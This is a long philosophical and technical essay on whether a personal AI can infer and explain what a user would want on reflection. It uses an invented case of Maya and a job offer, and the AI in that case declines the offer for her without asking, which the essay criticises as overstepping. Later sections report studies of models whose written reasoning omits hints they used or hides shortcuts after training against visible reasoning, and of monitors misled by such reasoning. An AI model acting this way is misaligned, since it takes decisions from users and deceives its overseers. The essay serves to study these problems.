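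Sarch (2011) examines Rosati's five arguments for the general idea that a thing can benefit a person only if she can care about it, and concludes that none succeeds. Hawkins keeps part of this idea for goods that a person has now, but thinks no such link is needed for goods that she could have. She finds it incredible that writing could be intrinsically good at present for Samia, who writes for a newspaper but gets neither pleasure nor happiness from writing and sees no value in it. Her example of a possible good involves Martha, an artist whose regular bouts of severe depression feed her work. A drug would end them and let her have close relationships and other successes, but it would slightly change her personality and make her much less creative. Hawkins asks us to suppose that the medicated life is the best one open to Martha. Even between bouts, and with an accurate description of that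 life, Martha may not be drawn to it, particularly if she can't identify with the woman she would become.

This account of what is good for Martha is convincing, but it leaves open who may act on it. Few people would conclude that her doctor may secretly put the drug in her coffee. Hawkins says that relatives of a severely depressed person should help her out of the depression because she can't appreciate her own situation. But severe depression damages a person's ability to respond to anything, and Maya responds to many things, including the job. The AI may therefore be right to recommend something that Maya couldn't now accept, but it would need a justification beyond her own good to carry it out over her refusal.

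### Whether anyone could be the adviser

The discussion so far has assumed that someone could in principle know the ideal self's verdict. Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, argues that the approach is unworkable. To compare two lives properly, the adviser seems to need to experience each as the person living it would, and experiencing one can make that impossible for the other. If Maya's contentment in her home town depends on never having lived anywhere else, an adviser who has lived both lives can't experience that contentment as she would. Sobel considers giving the adviser amnesia between lives, but at the end she must still recall both and judge them from a single standpoint. Murphy (1999) quotes his more general worry that the limitations removed by full information "play a fundamental role in shaping our capacity to value". Maya treasures evenings with her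 father partly because there won't be many more and she can't be in two places. It isn't obvious what they would be worth to someone without those limits.

Rosati argues that the adviser's own character matters, because she has to compare the different people Maya might become, and it takes a certain character to appreciate a certain life. The Maya who would thrive in the new firm is perhaps more competitive than the Maya who would thrive at home. If the adviser has one of these characters, she is biased. If she has a third character that can appreciate both lives, Maya can ask why a stranger's preferences should bind her.

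Richard Brandt defined the good as what a person would want after vividly considering the relevant facts. Velleman (1988) raised a further difficulty for this definition, which is that the same facts can be vivid in more than one way. The AI could present the distance to the new city to Maya as "four hours by train", as a line on a map, or as a picture of her father eating alone. All three are accurate, but they would probably move her by different amounts. Full information doesn't determine which one the ideal Maya has in mind, so whoever designs the idealisation decides.

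Railton had anticipated some of this. He granted that giving a person so much information might, like many measuring instruments, disturb what it was meant to measure, in this case the person's wishes, and he called for caution. On definiteness, he replied that we are fairly sure how people's wants would alter with small changes in belief. For example, if Lonnie learned what milk would do to him, he would no longer want to act on his craving. A large change might be a chain of small ones, provided their order made no difference to the result, which Railton admitted was a big "if". He also accepted that there could be ties, so if A+ found several sets of wants equally appealing, several things would be equally best for A.

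A personal AI has an easier task than A+, because a month of reflection would change Maya far less than omniscience would, and she would still be recognisably herself. But Railton's "if" condition may not hold even for a month of reflection, since Maya's answer could depend on how she spends it.

*Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV*, an essay that a blogger called crazy88 co-wrote, suggests giving up the single viewpoint. ("CEV" is coherent extrapolated volition, Yudkowsky's scheme.) A system would simulate several versions of a person, extrapolated from different starting times along different paths, and let some of them vote and trade in a kind of parliament. This doesn't need a perfect judge if it is used to find out what is good for someone rather than to define it. No single mind has to contain every life, but somebody still has to decide which versions get a vote. Suppose that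 90% of the simulated Mayas who spend the month at home would decline, and 40% of those who visit the city would. If four-fifths of the parliament stayed at home, the vote to decline is 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 40%, or 80%. If only one-fifth did, it is 50%. The AI could report either figure honestly, so Maya would need to know the mix to interpret it.

### Choosing how far to defer

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith's best guess about value in general had long been a view of this kind. On his version, which is stronger than Railton's, a thing is valuable relative to a person *because* her idealised self would favour it. The idealised self's attitude would then make the thing valuable, rather than Railton's facts about dehydration. Carlsmith came to think this view has three problems, which he labels circularity, indeterminacy and passivity.

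Trying to say which idealisation counts leads to circularity. If a robot had a goal written into its code, a programmer could add knowledge and intelligence while holding the goal fixed. People have no such line of code, only a mix of desires, habits and second thoughts, and the idealisation is supposed to tell us what their values are. We can identify an ideal judge of the time because there is a correct time to check her answers against, but by hypothesis there is no independent answer about a person's values.

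Carlsmith considers three ways to choose the method of reflection. The first is to use a standard set by the world, such as full information. That would remove factual mistakes, but facts alone don't determine how Maya should weigh ambition against loyalty, or why her calm opinions should count for more than her passionate ones. The second is to rely on her present attitudes. She may be as torn about how to reflect as she is about the job, though, and relying on her current opinions about reflection would make them immune to criticism. The third is to rely on her idealised attitudes, but this is circular, and a method can too easily produce attitudes that favour it. Someone who has been brainwashed may well praise the brainwashing, and a Maya who has spent the month at home may say that home was the right place to think.

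To show how hard it is to tell insight from corruption, he imagines a novel that reliably turns its readers into egoists without falsehoods or errors of logic. An altruist learns that it would convert him too. He now regards the book as a kind of brainwashing, but after reading it he would say that it had opened his eyes. What his ideal self would want therefore depends on whether that self has read the novel, and full information seems to require reading everything, including this book.

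If different acceptable methods of reflection, or the same experiences in a different order, lead to different values, then what a person would want on reflection is indeterminate. Carlsmith allows that the results might converge. Even if they don't, they may agree about a good deal. One of his examples is Ernesto, who will die under a boulder unless he cuts off his own hand, and who can't bring himself to want to. It is hard to think of a plausible ideal Ernesto who would rather he died there, so an adviser could argue forcefully in such a case. The ideal versions of Maya want different things depending on where they spent October, so her AI can't claim anything like the same agreement.

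The problem of passivity is that a person may treat her own choices as attempts to match an answer that already exists. Carlsmith asks what happens when she reaches the ideal conditions. If the right choice is whatever she would choose with full information, and she now has full information, she can't find out what to do by asking what she would choose. She has to decide. Maya, too, would have to make a decision at the end of her month rather than discover an existing answer. If an AI forecasts that decision and acts on the forecast, nobody ever makes the decision.

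Carlsmith concludes that hypothetical selves are possible advisers, and that each person chooses how much authority to give them. He would trust a version of himself that had seen more of the world and had unlimited patience but was no cleverer than he is. He trusts imagined selves less as they become more alien. One objection is that this gives too much authority to the present self, whose ignorance and impulsiveness were the reason for idealising in the first place. A compromise is to idealise in small steps and have the person approve each one before the next. Maya could agree to a night's sleep, then to a talk with her father, and then decide whether she wanted another fortnight.

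On this view, the AI owes Maya descriptions of several possible selves rather than a single forecast, an account of how each came to think as she does, and the freedom to follow none of them. It might describe the Maya who stayed at home, the one who visited the city, and the one who first asked her father what he wanted. The choice of which selves to describe can steer Maya as well as inform her, so she should be able to add others. For example, she may care more about what she would think at sixty than about what she would think next month in any of these cases.

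### What a good assistant would do

All of these views try to get someone's wishes right, but they differ over whose. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue that preferences are the wrong target for a general-purpose assistant. They don't object to preference matching in narrow tasks such as buying groceries or planning a trip, where people are usually willing to trade cost against comfort. When Maya asks for a cheap flight, for example, the AI can rank the flights. Preference matching becomes a problem when a system has to help one person across many parts of life over a long period.

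One reason is that preferences can be incomplete. Maya may have no settled ranking of the job and her father. If the two were exactly tied, another £500 a year should make her prefer the job. If she is just as torn after the raise, the options weren't tied, and she may have no common scale for comparing them. The AI could still correctly predict that she would decline the job, but that wouldn't show that declining was better.

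People construct their preferences from values and reasons, so an AI that matches a preference may miss the values and reasons behind it. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues regard idealised preferences, which they call "informed preferences", as a partial solution. These help when someone is learning about the world or her own tastes, but not when her values change, because her later preferences may be no better informed than her earlier ones.

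The paper proposes replacing preferences with standards that fit an AI's role. For a personal AI, the standard is the ideal of a good assistant. Such an assistant doesn't assume that it knows for certain what the user wants, or that what it learned in one setting applies in another. When the user faces a hard choice between options that may not be comparable, it helps her make the most informed decision possible without judging which option is best. It also lets her values grow and change without manipulating them. By this standard, Maya's AI overstepped when it told her to decline. It should have reminded her of the earlier move, offered to ask the company about remote work, and told her that it couldn't say which life was better.

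Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also say that a good assistant respects a person's values, and that these can take priority over her immediate requests. An AI could use this to bring back the original recommendation, by classing Maya's wish to be near her father as a value and her wish to accept the job as a preference. But Maya might say that ambition is one of her values too. Sorting her wishes into values and preferences takes as much guesswork as the forecast did.

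One practical advantage of a role standard over a forecast is that Maya can read the standard before she signs up. The paper calls for the people affected to negotiate such standards, and acknowledges that it can't give a definitive list. But a rule such as "never refuse an offer on the user's behalf without asking" is short enough for her to understand and object to. She also doesn't need to know what she would want in a month to tell whether the AI has followed it.

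## Can the step from present to idealised preferences be made interpretable?

A rule against refusing offers without asking her would stop Maya's AI from sending the refusal. The AI could still predict what she would want after a month and advise her on that basis. She might reasonably ask how it got from her messages to that prediction.

She could be asking whether the grounds the AI gives are the ones that produced its advice, or whether it has correctly predicted what she would want on reflection. If the AI truthfully reports that it relied on her regret over the earlier move, its explanation is faithful, but its advice may still be wrong if she regretted the damp flat rather than the move itself. The AI could also predict correctly but cite the regret when it had mostly relied on something else. Interpretability research mostly helps with the first question. Answering the second requires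 comparing predictions with what people go on to want.

How much of the extrapolation step people can inspect depends on where it is. It could be in a written profile of Maya, in a reward model (a program that gives each option a score), in the reasoning that the AI writes out before it answers, or in the AI's weights, the billions of numbers that developers adjust during training. A real system would probably spread it over several of these. Maya can read a profile, and she can read the written reasoning if the company shows it to her. Reading scores and weights takes special tools and access to the system, which usually only the developer has.

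### A profile that the user can read

Recommender systems have usually represented each person as a vector, a list of numbers that means nothing to the person it describes. A written profile uses sentences, such as "likes to be near her father". The user can delete a wrong line or add a missing one, as *Reproducing Transparent and Scrutable Recommendations* (2026) points out. Using written profiles doesn't seem to reduce accuracy much. According to *SteerEval* (2026), most studies have found that recommenders that use them do about as well as existing systems, and sometimes better.

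*CLEAR* (Guo, Mirghaderi and colleagues, 2026) describes a large system of this kind that Meta runs on Instagram and Facebook. A language model proposes interests from a user's recent activity. The system then looks for events in the user's history that support each interest, drops any interest with fewer than three, and shows the user part of the resulting list. Anything the user adds or removes overrides what the system infers later.

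Guo and colleagues call such a list legible if people can judge from it whether the system has understood them, and steerable if changing it changes what they see. In a separate test of legibility, 393 users rated 7,261 displayed interests and judged about 88.5% of them accurate. When users rejected an interest, 41% of the time it was because they had viewed the content without being interested in it, and another 29% of the time because the interest had been a passing one. In these cases, the system correctly recorded what users had viewed but wrongly inferred a lasting interest from it. Maya's AI could make the same mistake with her messages from three bad weeks, even if it linked every line of her profile to a dated message.

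To test steerability, the team switched off parts of the system for randomly chosen users. With everything switched on, the share of newly added interests that received a matching video the same day was 33.5 percentage points higher. So the list affects what people see, but it doesn't fully explain it, because the list is one layer of a much larger recommender. In a separate check, the system could link only 54.4% of the events in people's histories to any interest it had kept.

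Meta's list also covers only present preferences. A similar profile of Maya might include "regretted her last move" and "visits her father most weeks", and a language model would predict from those lines that she would decline. She could check and correct every line without seeing how the model got from them to the prediction. The AI would have to write that step down as a separate entry, such as "after time to think, puts family ahead of salary", for Maya to see and dispute it. But the AI might not use the entry when giving advice, so somebody should also delete it and check whether the advice changes.

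Users can recognise themselves in a profile that doesn't produce good recommendations. *SciNUP* (2025) cites a study of music recommendation in which the profiles that listeners found most representative were only slightly more likely to produce good recommendations. One possible reason is that developers who train a model to write profiles need a task that defines a good profile. *Self-supervised User Profile Generation for Personalization* (2026) lists user engagement among the targets they have used. A profile that predicts well what Maya will tap on may describe poorly what she cares about.

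Behaviour can also reveal a preference without revealing the reason for it. In *Elicitive User Interfaces* (2026), three people broadly agreed with profiles that a system had learned from their behaviour. One wanted the system to ask more questions, explaining that they couldn't tell whether it was searching the internet. "Prefers more questions" would have been an accurate profile entry, but this person might have stopped wanting the questions if the system had shown when it was searching. To extrapolate a preference, the AI needs to know the reason for it, because the reason determines whether the preference would persist given new information.

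Written profiles also carry a privacy risk. *Controllable and Content-Based Recommendations* (2026) notes that they let both users and auditors spot when a profile describes someone poorly, but may reveal sensitive preferences. Anyone who got hold of Maya's profile would learn about her father's illness from one plain sentence.

### Turning choices into scores and principles

A reward model learns from choices instead of describing the person in words. Puech, Salakhutdinov and Bertsimas (2026), in *Online LLM Personalization from Pairwise Preferences Across Users*, built a compact one for a chatbot tutor that can answer in six styles, such as rigorous proofs or worked examples. The tutor shows a student two answers and records which one the student picks. The model gives each student a list of weights, θ, and gives each style a list of features, φ, that depends on the question. A style's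 score is θ · φ, and the chance that the student picks the first answer over the second is

σ(β × (score₁ − score₂))

where σ is a function that turns any number into a probability, and β is how reliably people pick what they prefer. If β is 4 and the first answer scores half a point higher, the student picks it about 88% of the time. The students in the benchmark were language models playing a part.

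This model has only seven weights per student, one for each style and one for how closely the student's choices follow another model's ratings of which style suits the question. A developer could read all seven but would find it harder to tell where they came from, because the system starts each new student from a pattern it learned from earlier students. A reward model for Maya might similarly start from what other people with ailing parents chose. Part of what the AI presents as her considered wish would then come from strangers, whose data she can't see.

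The formula also treats any choice that goes against the scores as a random slip. The essay *Learning (meta-)preferences* objects that people's lapses aren't random. People put off tasks they want to get done, and an addict may keep choosing a drug but wish they had never started. A system can't tell from behaviour alone whether the addict really prefers to take the drug or to be free of it. Its answer depends on what it assumes about human irrationality, so much of a reward model's extrapolation step is hidden in that assumption.

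The essay proposes making the assumption explicit. The AI would start with the preferences that a person's behaviour reveals and then correct them for biases, but it could count something as a bias only if the person would agree, at some level, that it was one. Maya's AI might list two corrections, one for her excitement on the evening the offer arrived and one for her wish to keep up with better-paid friends. She might accept the first and reject the second because she sees competing with her friends as part of who she is. This is probably the most promising way to make the extrapolation step interpretable, because Maya would see each change the AI made to her present wishes. The AI could still steer her answers through its choice of questions, so the essay suggests using past behaviour, such as last year's, which the AI can no longer affect.

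Researchers can also try to recover a person's principles from a record of their choices. Constitutional AI trains language models to follow a written list of principles, called a constitution. *Inverse Constitutional AI* (Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues, 2024) does the reverse. It starts with pairs of texts and a record of which one somebody preferred, and looks for a list of at most *n* principles that gives the highest agreement with those choices. A language model first suggests principles that might explain each choice, such as "select the more polite output". The method groups similar suggestions and keeps one from each group. It then tests how well each remaining principle helps a language model reproduce the recorded choices, and the best performers form the constitution.

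The method can find preferences that a language model wouldn't assume by default. In one test, the team reversed all of people's choices between chatbot answers. GPT-4o agreed with 27% of the reversed choices without a constitution, and with 66% when given one that the method had derived from 65 other reversed choices. The team also wrote constitutions of three principles each for two individuals, using only nine choices from one and 12 from the other. Each constitution fitted its own person better than the other one, but there were too few choices to test them on new ones.

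Findeis and colleagues acknowledge that several constitutions may fit the same choices equally well. Suppose Maya turned down a transfer abroad last year and spends most of her holidays near home. "Stay close to your father" and "avoid upheaval" both explain this, but they lead to different advice if her father would happily move with her. Maya might be proud of the first principle and embarrassed by the second, and her past choices can't show which one she would endorse on reflection. The method also can't show that a person used a principle, only that it fits what they chose. So the AI should present the recovered principles to Maya as questions, not as discoveries about her.

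### When two changes reverse a choice together

Even if the AI names every correction it makes, it still has to explain how much each one mattered. Suppose that Maya's AI scores how strongly she favours accepting the job, with a positive score meaning that she would accept. It considers two changes. One is to add facts that she is missing, for example that the new firm expects people to work most weekends. The other is to apply her settled values, meaning the importance she has given to family and career over two years rather than on the evening of the offer. In this invented example, the AI gets four scores:

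| | Values as they are tonight | Settled values |
|---|---|---|
| **What she knows now** | +20 | +10 |
| **With the missing facts** | +5 | −15 |

She would decline only if both changes were made together, which gives a score of −15. She would still accept if she only learned about the weekends (+5) or only gave family its usual importance (+10).

A single reason, such as "you would decline because of the weekend work", would mislead Maya, because by the AI's own scores the weekend work isn't enough to make her decline. She would learn about it, find that she still wants the job, and conclude that the AI had misjudged her, although it predicted that she would still want the job at this point. "You would decline because family matters more to you" has the same fault. A single reason would also hide how easily the recommendation could change. Both changes are necessary for the −15, so if the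 firm doesn't expect weekend work, or if the AI is wrong about her settled values, the prediction switches back to accepting.

The AI could instead divide the total fall of 35 points between the two changes, but the result depends on which change it makes first:

| | Due to the facts | Due to the values |
|---|---|---|
| **Facts first** | −15 | −20 |
| **Values first** | −25 | −10 |
| **Average** | −20 | −15 |

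The values seem to matter more if the AI starts with the facts, and the facts seem to matter much more if it starts with the values. Averaging each one's contribution over both orders treats the orders equally, and the two averages add up to the full −35. This is the Shapley value, a method from game theory for sharing a joint result among several contributors. Developers often use it to explain the output of machine-learning models.

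The average can also mislead. "The facts account for −20" suggests that the facts alone would bring Maya's score down to zero, when they would bring it down to +5. The two changes lower the score by 15 and 10 points when made separately, but by 35 when made together, because losing her weekends matters more to Maya if she gives her father more importance. The average splits the extra 10 points evenly between the two changes, which hides this connection. Showing her all four scores would be clearer. That is easy with two changes, but ten would produce 1,024 combinations, and the AI or its developers would have to choose which ones she sees.

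Guo and colleagues had the same difficulty when they measured how much each part of Meta's system contributed. They removed the parts one after another and attributed losses of 8.7 percentage points to a boost in the ranking, 11.1 to reserved places at the top of the feed and 13.7 to a dedicated search for matching videos. They warn that these figures hold only for the order in which they removed the parts.

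Even a perfect breakdown would describe only what the model did. Suppose that if Maya had the facts and a month to think, she would be at +12 and would happily take the job. The AI's four scores and the averages would be unchanged, and would still correctly explain why the AI advised her to decline.

Maya can test part of it herself. She knows how she feels now, and once the AI tells her about the weekends, she can say how she feels then. The AI predicted that she would still lean slightly towards accepting. If she is horrified, or doesn't care at all, she has found a mistake in the model. She can't test the two scores that depend on her settled values in the same way, because the AI estimated those values for her.

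### Displaying what a chatbot assumes about its user

If the developers had trained the AI on Maya's own writing, as Branwen proposes, much of the extrapolation step would be in its weights, which nobody can read directly. But researchers can record the activity inside a model as it processes a conversation and train a simple classifier, called a probe, to detect one particular thing in that activity.

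Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, used probes to find out how an open chatbot model, LLaMa2Chat-13B, represented its user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status. They trained the probes on thousands of conversations in which language models played users with known attributes. On conversations held back from training, the best probes identified the attributes with 94–98% accuracy.

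A probe might pick up information that the model contains but never uses. To check, the team pushed the model's internal activity towards opposite values of each attribute and compared the answers to 30 questions. GPT-4 correctly matched the answers to the kinds of user in 93–100% of cases. In one case, the chatbot's original answer about travel to Hawaii included both direct and connecting flights. After the team set the user's socioeconomic status to low, the answer stated that there were no direct flights.

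The team then put the four readings in a panel beside the chat, where users could see and override them, and tried it with 19 people. After six turns of conversation, the readings for age, gender and education were right 78% of the time on average. One man was annoyed because the chatbot had taken him for a woman and kept suggesting dresses. The panel correctly showed the chatbot's mistaken assumption about him, and Chen and colleagues saw this happen several times. Such a reading is useful because the user can see why the advice is bad. If a panel showed Maya that her AI was treating her as someone who hates living in new places, she could see where the advice came from and that it was mistaken.

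It would be much harder to build a probe for what Maya would want on reflection, because the training examples need known answers. Developers can tell a language model to play a retired woman, but nobody has a large collection of people labelled with what they would want after a month's thought. Developers could still build probes for some of the ingredients, such as whether the model represents Maya as attached to her father. But a panel shows only what its designers thought to look for. If the AI's advice depended mostly on something else, such as her age, a panel about family and career would look complete while leaving out the main basis for the advice.

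Probes also require access to the model's internals. Outside researchers have that access if the developer has published the weights, as Meta had in this case. With a closed model, Maya would depend on the company to build the panel and to choose what it displays.

### Whether written reasoning is faithful

Many language models now write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Maya might find this the most natural place to look, since reading it requires no special tools. The chain of thought might mention her regret over the last move, then her father's health, and conclude that she would probably decline. But the model could have reached that conclusion in another way.

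Researchers usually test this by giving a model a question with a hint that points towards a particular answer. They pick out the cases in which the hint changed the model's answer and check whether its written reasoning mentions the hint. The best-known study is Anthropic's *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). As Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026) reports, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hints it had used in 25% of cases on average, and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. In another experiment, the researchers rewarded models for wrong answers that followed the hints. The models learned to give those answers and often gave false justifications instead of mentioning the hints.

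Those models are now old. *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation* (Dhoot, Hao and Roe, 2026) reports a similar test on eleven models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. Some hints gave the answer in a tag next to the question, and others required a calculation. All eleven models followed the simple hints more often than chance would explain, often without mentioning them. GPT-5.5 was the worst, silently following simple hints 38 percentage points more often than it would have picked the same answers without a hint. For two models the figure was three points. When the hint required a calculation, silent following dropped close to the chance level for most models, and to five points above it for GPT-5.5. This is probably because models often need to write out a hard calculation to do it, though some may have ignored hints they couldn't work out.

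This is reassuring about problems that a model has to work through in writing, but Maya's case may not be one of them. A judgement based on a thousand weak cues in her messages is probably more like recognising a face than doing long division, and the model could reach it before writing anything. *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* (2026) describes a study by Mirtaheri and Belkin that used probes to read a model's internal activity before it started writing and predict whether it would use a hint. The probes' predictions were as accurate as those of another language model that had read all of the written reasoning.

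Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that the hint test is too harsh. Any short text has to leave things out, so reasoning can omit a hint and still be faithful in what it includes. They applied other tests to reasoning that had failed the hint test, such as replacing the whole text with three dots to see whether the answer changed. In some models, more than half of this reasoning passed another test. *Lie to Me* (2026) cites earlier work in which different measures of faithfulness disagreed on the same data.

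Zaman and Srivastava also had models answer the same question many times. When given a hint that a Stanford professor favoured some answer, one small model mentioned the hint at least once in 16 attempts about 90% of the time. They take this as a sign that the missing mentions were omissions rather than concealment. They may be right, but it wouldn't help Maya much, because she would normally read only one explanation. If each attempt had the same independent chance of mentioning the hint, a chance of only 13% would be enough to produce that result. With two other kinds of hint, more attempts made little difference.

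Even when the reasoning leaves nothing important out, a reader may be unable to tell which parts of it mattered. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, measured this for mathematics problems. They stopped a model after each step of its reasoning, let it continue 50 times from that point, and counted how often it reached its original answer. A step's importance is

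*A* = *Q* − *V*

where *V* is the chance of reaching that answer before the step and *Q* is the chance after it. In one solution, two steps looked almost the same, as the model wondered each time whether it had made an error. The first made no difference to the outcome, while the second raised the chance of reaching the final answer from about 52% to 94%.

For one small model, only about 1.8% of the steps made a clear difference. Du and colleagues asked other language models to pick out these steps from the text. Noise in the measurements limited how well any model could score, but even the best scored far below that limit. Judges that the team trained for the task did better but still missed most of the important steps in correct solutions. The team didn't test human readers. Maya might do better than a language model at spotting what matters in a text about her own life, but she can't check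 whether the step that strikes her as decisive was decisive for the model.

The same team looked at 100 everyday moral disputes, which are closer to Maya's problem. Without a hint, 58% of a small model's responses included at least one step that clearly affected the verdict. With a hint about who was in the wrong, only 15% did, so in most cases the verdict was mostly settled before the reasoning began. Similarly, if a company told a personal AI to discourage users from moving to a city where its service wasn't available, the AI might write several thoughtful paragraphs about Maya's father that had little effect on its advice.

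### How training can make the reasoning less honest

Developers can accidentally make a model's written reasoning less faithful. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) sets out Google's approach to the safety of one of its newest models. The model's safety card describes a small training run, not part of any product, in which a penalty for taking shortcuts reached the model's written reasoning. Cheng (2026) quotes the results in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*. Words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, but signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% at the start of the run to 36.4% by the end. In a comparable run where the reasoning wasn't visible to the training process, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before, so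 the penalty was probably the cause.

The same thing could happen to a personal AI without anyone intending it. Suppose that Maya's AI writes, "She is frightened of failing in a bigger firm", and that users tend to give low ratings when they read sentences like this. If the company trains the AI on those ratings, the AI may learn to leave such sentences out while still making the same judgement, which would make its written reasoning kinder but less informative.

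Google avoids training its models directly against the systems that monitor their reasoning, according to its safety report, quoted in thezvi's *Gemini 4 Argon*. Such a policy is easy to break by mistake. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes how Anthropic did so in about 8% of the training episodes for Claude Mythos Preview, at least the company's second such incident. Some newer models may also do less of their reasoning in words. Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026) relays a press report that OpenAI's Astra uses "recurrent depth", a technique that lets it work outside the usual sequence of written steps.

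Reading the reasoning can even make a reader worse at finding problems. Exame reports a simulation by the UK AI Security Institute in which GPT-6.2 Astra checked records of another model's actions for violations. It missed 19% of the violations when it saw only the actions, and 51% when it also saw the full written reasoning. OpenAI hasn't explained why or said how many records this covered, and in other studies, reading the reasoning helped. The reasoning may have provided an innocent explanation for actions that would otherwise have looked suspicious. A warm and sensible account of why she would rather stay could mislead Maya in the same way.

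A better check is to change the reasoning and see whether the conclusion changes. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) inserts errors into a model's reasoning and observes whether the rest follows from them. Maya's developer could replace "she regretted her last move" with "she enjoyed her last move" and let the AI continue. If it still advised her to decline, the advice probably didn't depend on her regret, however prominent it was in the explanation. If the AI let Maya edit its profile of her, she could run a rougher version herself by removing the entry about the move and asking again.

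## How well can a model predict what a person would want?

If Maya deletes an entry from her profile and the advice changes, she learns what the advice depended on, but not whether the advice was right. Medical researchers have long tested predictions of what people would want, because relatives and doctors often have to decide for patients who can't speak for themselves.

### How often relatives are right

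When a patient can't make a decision, most US states tell doctors to turn to a surrogate, usually a close relative. The surrogate should decide as the patient would have, which is called substituted judgment. For example, a woman whose father is in a coma may have to say whether he would have agreed to dialysis, regardless of what she would want in his place.

Researchers can't ask a patient in a coma whether his daughter correctly predicted what he would want, so they test surrogates like her with patients who can still answer. They describe a situation, such as a stroke that has left the patient in a coma and on a breathing machine, and ask whether doctors should try to revive him if his heart stops. The patient answers, and the surrogate separately predicts the answer. *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* (Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, 2007)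 reports the combined result of 16 such studies, covering 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates and 19,526 pairs of answers. Surrogates were right about 68% of the time.

Surrogates chosen by the patients were no more accurate than those the law would have assigned, and surrogates who had discussed treatment with the patient beforehand did no better. In several studies, doctors were less accurate than relatives. Surrogates may be even less accurate when making real decisions, because they are grieving and have to take in difficult medical facts.

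A coin would get 50% of yes-or-no questions right, so 68% may sound like a modest success for people who know the patient well. But a coin is too easy a rival, because people agree with one another about many treatments. Shalowitz and colleagues therefore tried a simple rule based on what most Americans say they want. It predicts that a patient will want life-saving treatment if there is at least a 1% chance of ending up able to reason, remember and communicate, and will refuse it otherwise. On the scenarios where they could compare the two, the rule was right 78.5% of the time and surrogates 78.4%. (Both figures are above 68%, probably because these scenarios were easier than the rest.)

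The rule uses no information about the patient other than their prognosis. In these scenarios, surrogates were no more accurate overall than the rule, despite their long acquaintance with the patient. Any personal AI's predictions are worth comparing with a similarly simple rule. If 70% of people with an ailing parent turned down jobs in other cities, an AI could tell every such user "you would decline" and be right 70% of the time without reading any of their messages.

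Average accuracy also doesn't show whose wishes a model gets wrong. In one national survey, 75% of 1,311 adults said they wouldn't want to be kept alive in a coma with no chance of recovery. A rule that predicts refusal for everyone would be right about 75% of these adults but wrong about every person who wanted treatment. Maya might similarly belong to a minority that a generally accurate AI nearly always gets wrong.

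### Predictors for patients

In 2014, the bioethicists Annette Rid and David Wendler set out a fuller version of this idea, the Patient Preference Predictor. It would use a large survey of people's treatment preferences and characteristics such as age, religion, education, general values and experience of illness. A statistical model would then estimate what an incapacitated patient with similar characteristics would want. *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* (Funer and Hempeler, 2026) describes the three roles that Rid and Wendler considered for the prediction. It could only inform the discussion between doctors and relatives, serve as a weak default that would stand unless the surrogate objected, or serve as a strong default that would stand unless somebody had compelling reason to think it contradicted the patient's values.

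A working prototype took another decade. *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (Starke, Jox and colleagues, *NEJM AI*, 2025) used survey data from 1,811 people in Switzerland to predict whether each person would want resuscitation if their heart and breathing stopped. The team trained one model on demographic data, one on the kind of data found in health records, and one on richer information about the person's preferences. All three models predicted people's answers better than those people's partners did. The best accuracy was 70.6%, measured on people who weren't in the training data.

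That is about as good as surrogates in earlier studies, or slightly better, on a single yes-or-no question. How impressive it is depends on how evenly the answers were split. If two-thirds of people wanted resuscitation, a program that always predicted "yes" would be right 67% of the time. The comparison with partners is more informative because the partners predicted answers from the same group of people.

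Some philosophers object that even an accurate predictor of this kind would fail to respect the patient. On a strong version of this view, people who decide for a patient should use only reasons and evidence the patient would have considered. A man might refuse a breathing machine because of his faith or how his brother died, but he wouldn't refuse it because 80% of retired teachers do. This view is close to Williams's demand that a reason connect with the person's own motives, but it applies to the evidence others use when deciding for that person.

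*A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2024) tries to meet the objection by using data about the individual patient. Its example is S, a 26-year-old woman in a persistent vegetative state, whose husband and parents disagree about whether she would want tube feeding to continue. A population-based predictor might indicate that most young women of her background wouldn't. Earp and colleagues would instead train a language model further on material by or about S, such as her emails, health records and past treatment decisions. That model might predict that she, unlike most similar women, would want the feeding to continue.

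This model is called the Personalised Patient Preference Predictor, or P4. It would also predict how strongly S held her preference and how she would want others to make the decision, including how much say her family should have. That last prediction matters because some patients may care more about who decides than about the decision itself. But it also means using the model to predict whether the patient would have wanted anyone to use it, whereas the AI can simply ask a conscious user like Maya.

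### An old email as a reason

The P4 drew more than a dozen published replies, several hostile. Starke and Jox, who later helped build the Swiss prototype, argued that a language model can't understand the personal reasoning behind a patient's wishes the way someone who has shared the patient's life can. In *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*, Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026) give two answers to this objection.

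One answer is that surrogates can use a correct prediction without knowing the reasons behind it. If Grandpa wouldn't want treatment in a coma with less than a 25% chance of full mental recovery, it helps the family to know that, even if they never learn why. Earp and colleagues suggest that relatives can't be very good at reconstructing a patient's reasons either, or they would make better predictions. This is a fair defence of the P4's usefulness, but it doesn't answer the objection that an accurate prediction isn't enough.

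Earp and colleagues also suggest that the P4 could offer reasons for people to assess. In their example, it might cite an email of 6 June 1990 in which John told Jack, whose father couldn't communicate after a stroke, that he would never want to be kept alive like that. They call this a relevant but not decisive reason, to weigh against everything else known about John. This answer meets the objection better because the reason comes from John himself. But if he fell ill today, the email would be 36 years old, and he might have changed his mind after watching a friend live contentedly with the same disability.

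The email would be good evidence about John even if the P4 had made its prediction some other way and found the email afterwards. But then his family could learn what they needed from the email and ignore the prediction.

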